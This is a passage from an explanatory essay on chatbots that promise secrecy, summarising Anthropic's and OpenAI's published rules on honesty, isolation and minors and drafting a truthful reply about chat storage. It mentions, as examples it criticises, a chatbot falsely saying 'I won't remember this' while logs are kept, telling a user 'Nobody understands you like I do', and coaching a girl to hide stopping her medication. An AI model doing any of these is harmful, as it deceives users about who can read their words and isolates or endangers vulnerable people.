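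When a chatbot says "I won't remember this" but the company keeps logs, critics disagree about the remedy. Those who object to the deception would be satisfied if the chatbot mentioned the logs. Those who want the promise to be true would prefer that the company delete them, because a frightened user gains little from an accurate description of a risk she can't avoid.

The encrypted service divides people most, even though its claim of privacy is true. Supporters of strong privacy see such a service as the goal. Child-safety groups could reply that the operator can no longer notice a crisis and alert a parent. The dispute is about how to weigh a user's control over her words against other people's chance to help her, so it remains even when the claim is true. It seems reasonable to offer such a service to adults and to be much more cautious with children.

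### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Two leading companies publish the rules they want their models to follow. Anthropic released its own, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". This rules out even white lies, such as claiming to like an unwanted gift. One reason given is that Claude talks to so many people that a lie that seems kind in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

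That standard rules out a false assurance of confidentiality, even a comforting one. Anthropic also considers it deceptive to mislead people through implication or technically true statements, so Claude should not say "I won't remember this" to suggest that no record exists. The honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, not to role-play that the user has set up, so the pirates' secret is acceptable. If the user sincerely asks whether the conversation is private, Claude should answer truthfully.

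Askell and colleagues describe "fostering isolation" as corrosive. They let Claude comfort someone who relies on it, but want it to make clear that help from elsewhere matters too. Telling that person "Nobody understands you like I do" would be hard to reconcile with this. Anthropic's consumer app is for adults, but the company tells Claude to adjust its behaviour if there are signs that it is talking to a minor.

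The 27 October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) reaches similar results in a different way. By default, the model should not mislead users by making false statements or withholding facts that would materially change their understanding. Users can relax this for a game or role-play. The edition also tells models to support people's ties to others and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18, including one against helping teenagers hide unsafe behaviour from their caregivers. That principle would count against coaching a girl to conceal that she had stopped her medication, but it is narrower than a rule against asking a child to keep a conversation secret.

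Neither company appears to give its model a set answer to the question "Who will see this?" Unless the operator supplies the facts, a model can honestly say only that it doesn't know and that the user should assume somebody may read the conversation.

The rules also have limited reach. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. OpenAI commits not to let customisation in its own products override the more important rules in the *Model Spec*. It encourages companies that build on its models to do the same but, subject to its usage policies, does not require it. Many companion chatbots come from such companies. Both sets of rules describe how the developers want their models to behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as intended.

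### A truthful answer

An honest reply to "Can you keep a secret?" should correct the likely misunderstanding without frightening the user into silence. It should mention that a copy is stored and who might see it, and leave her free to talk to somebody else. The details must match the service, and the operator should include the storage period if it is fixed. On a typical service that stores chats and allows some human review, the chatbot could say, "I can't promise that. The company that runs me keeps a copy of this chat, and its staff or a court may see it. You can still talk to me about it, and you're free to tell anyone you trust."
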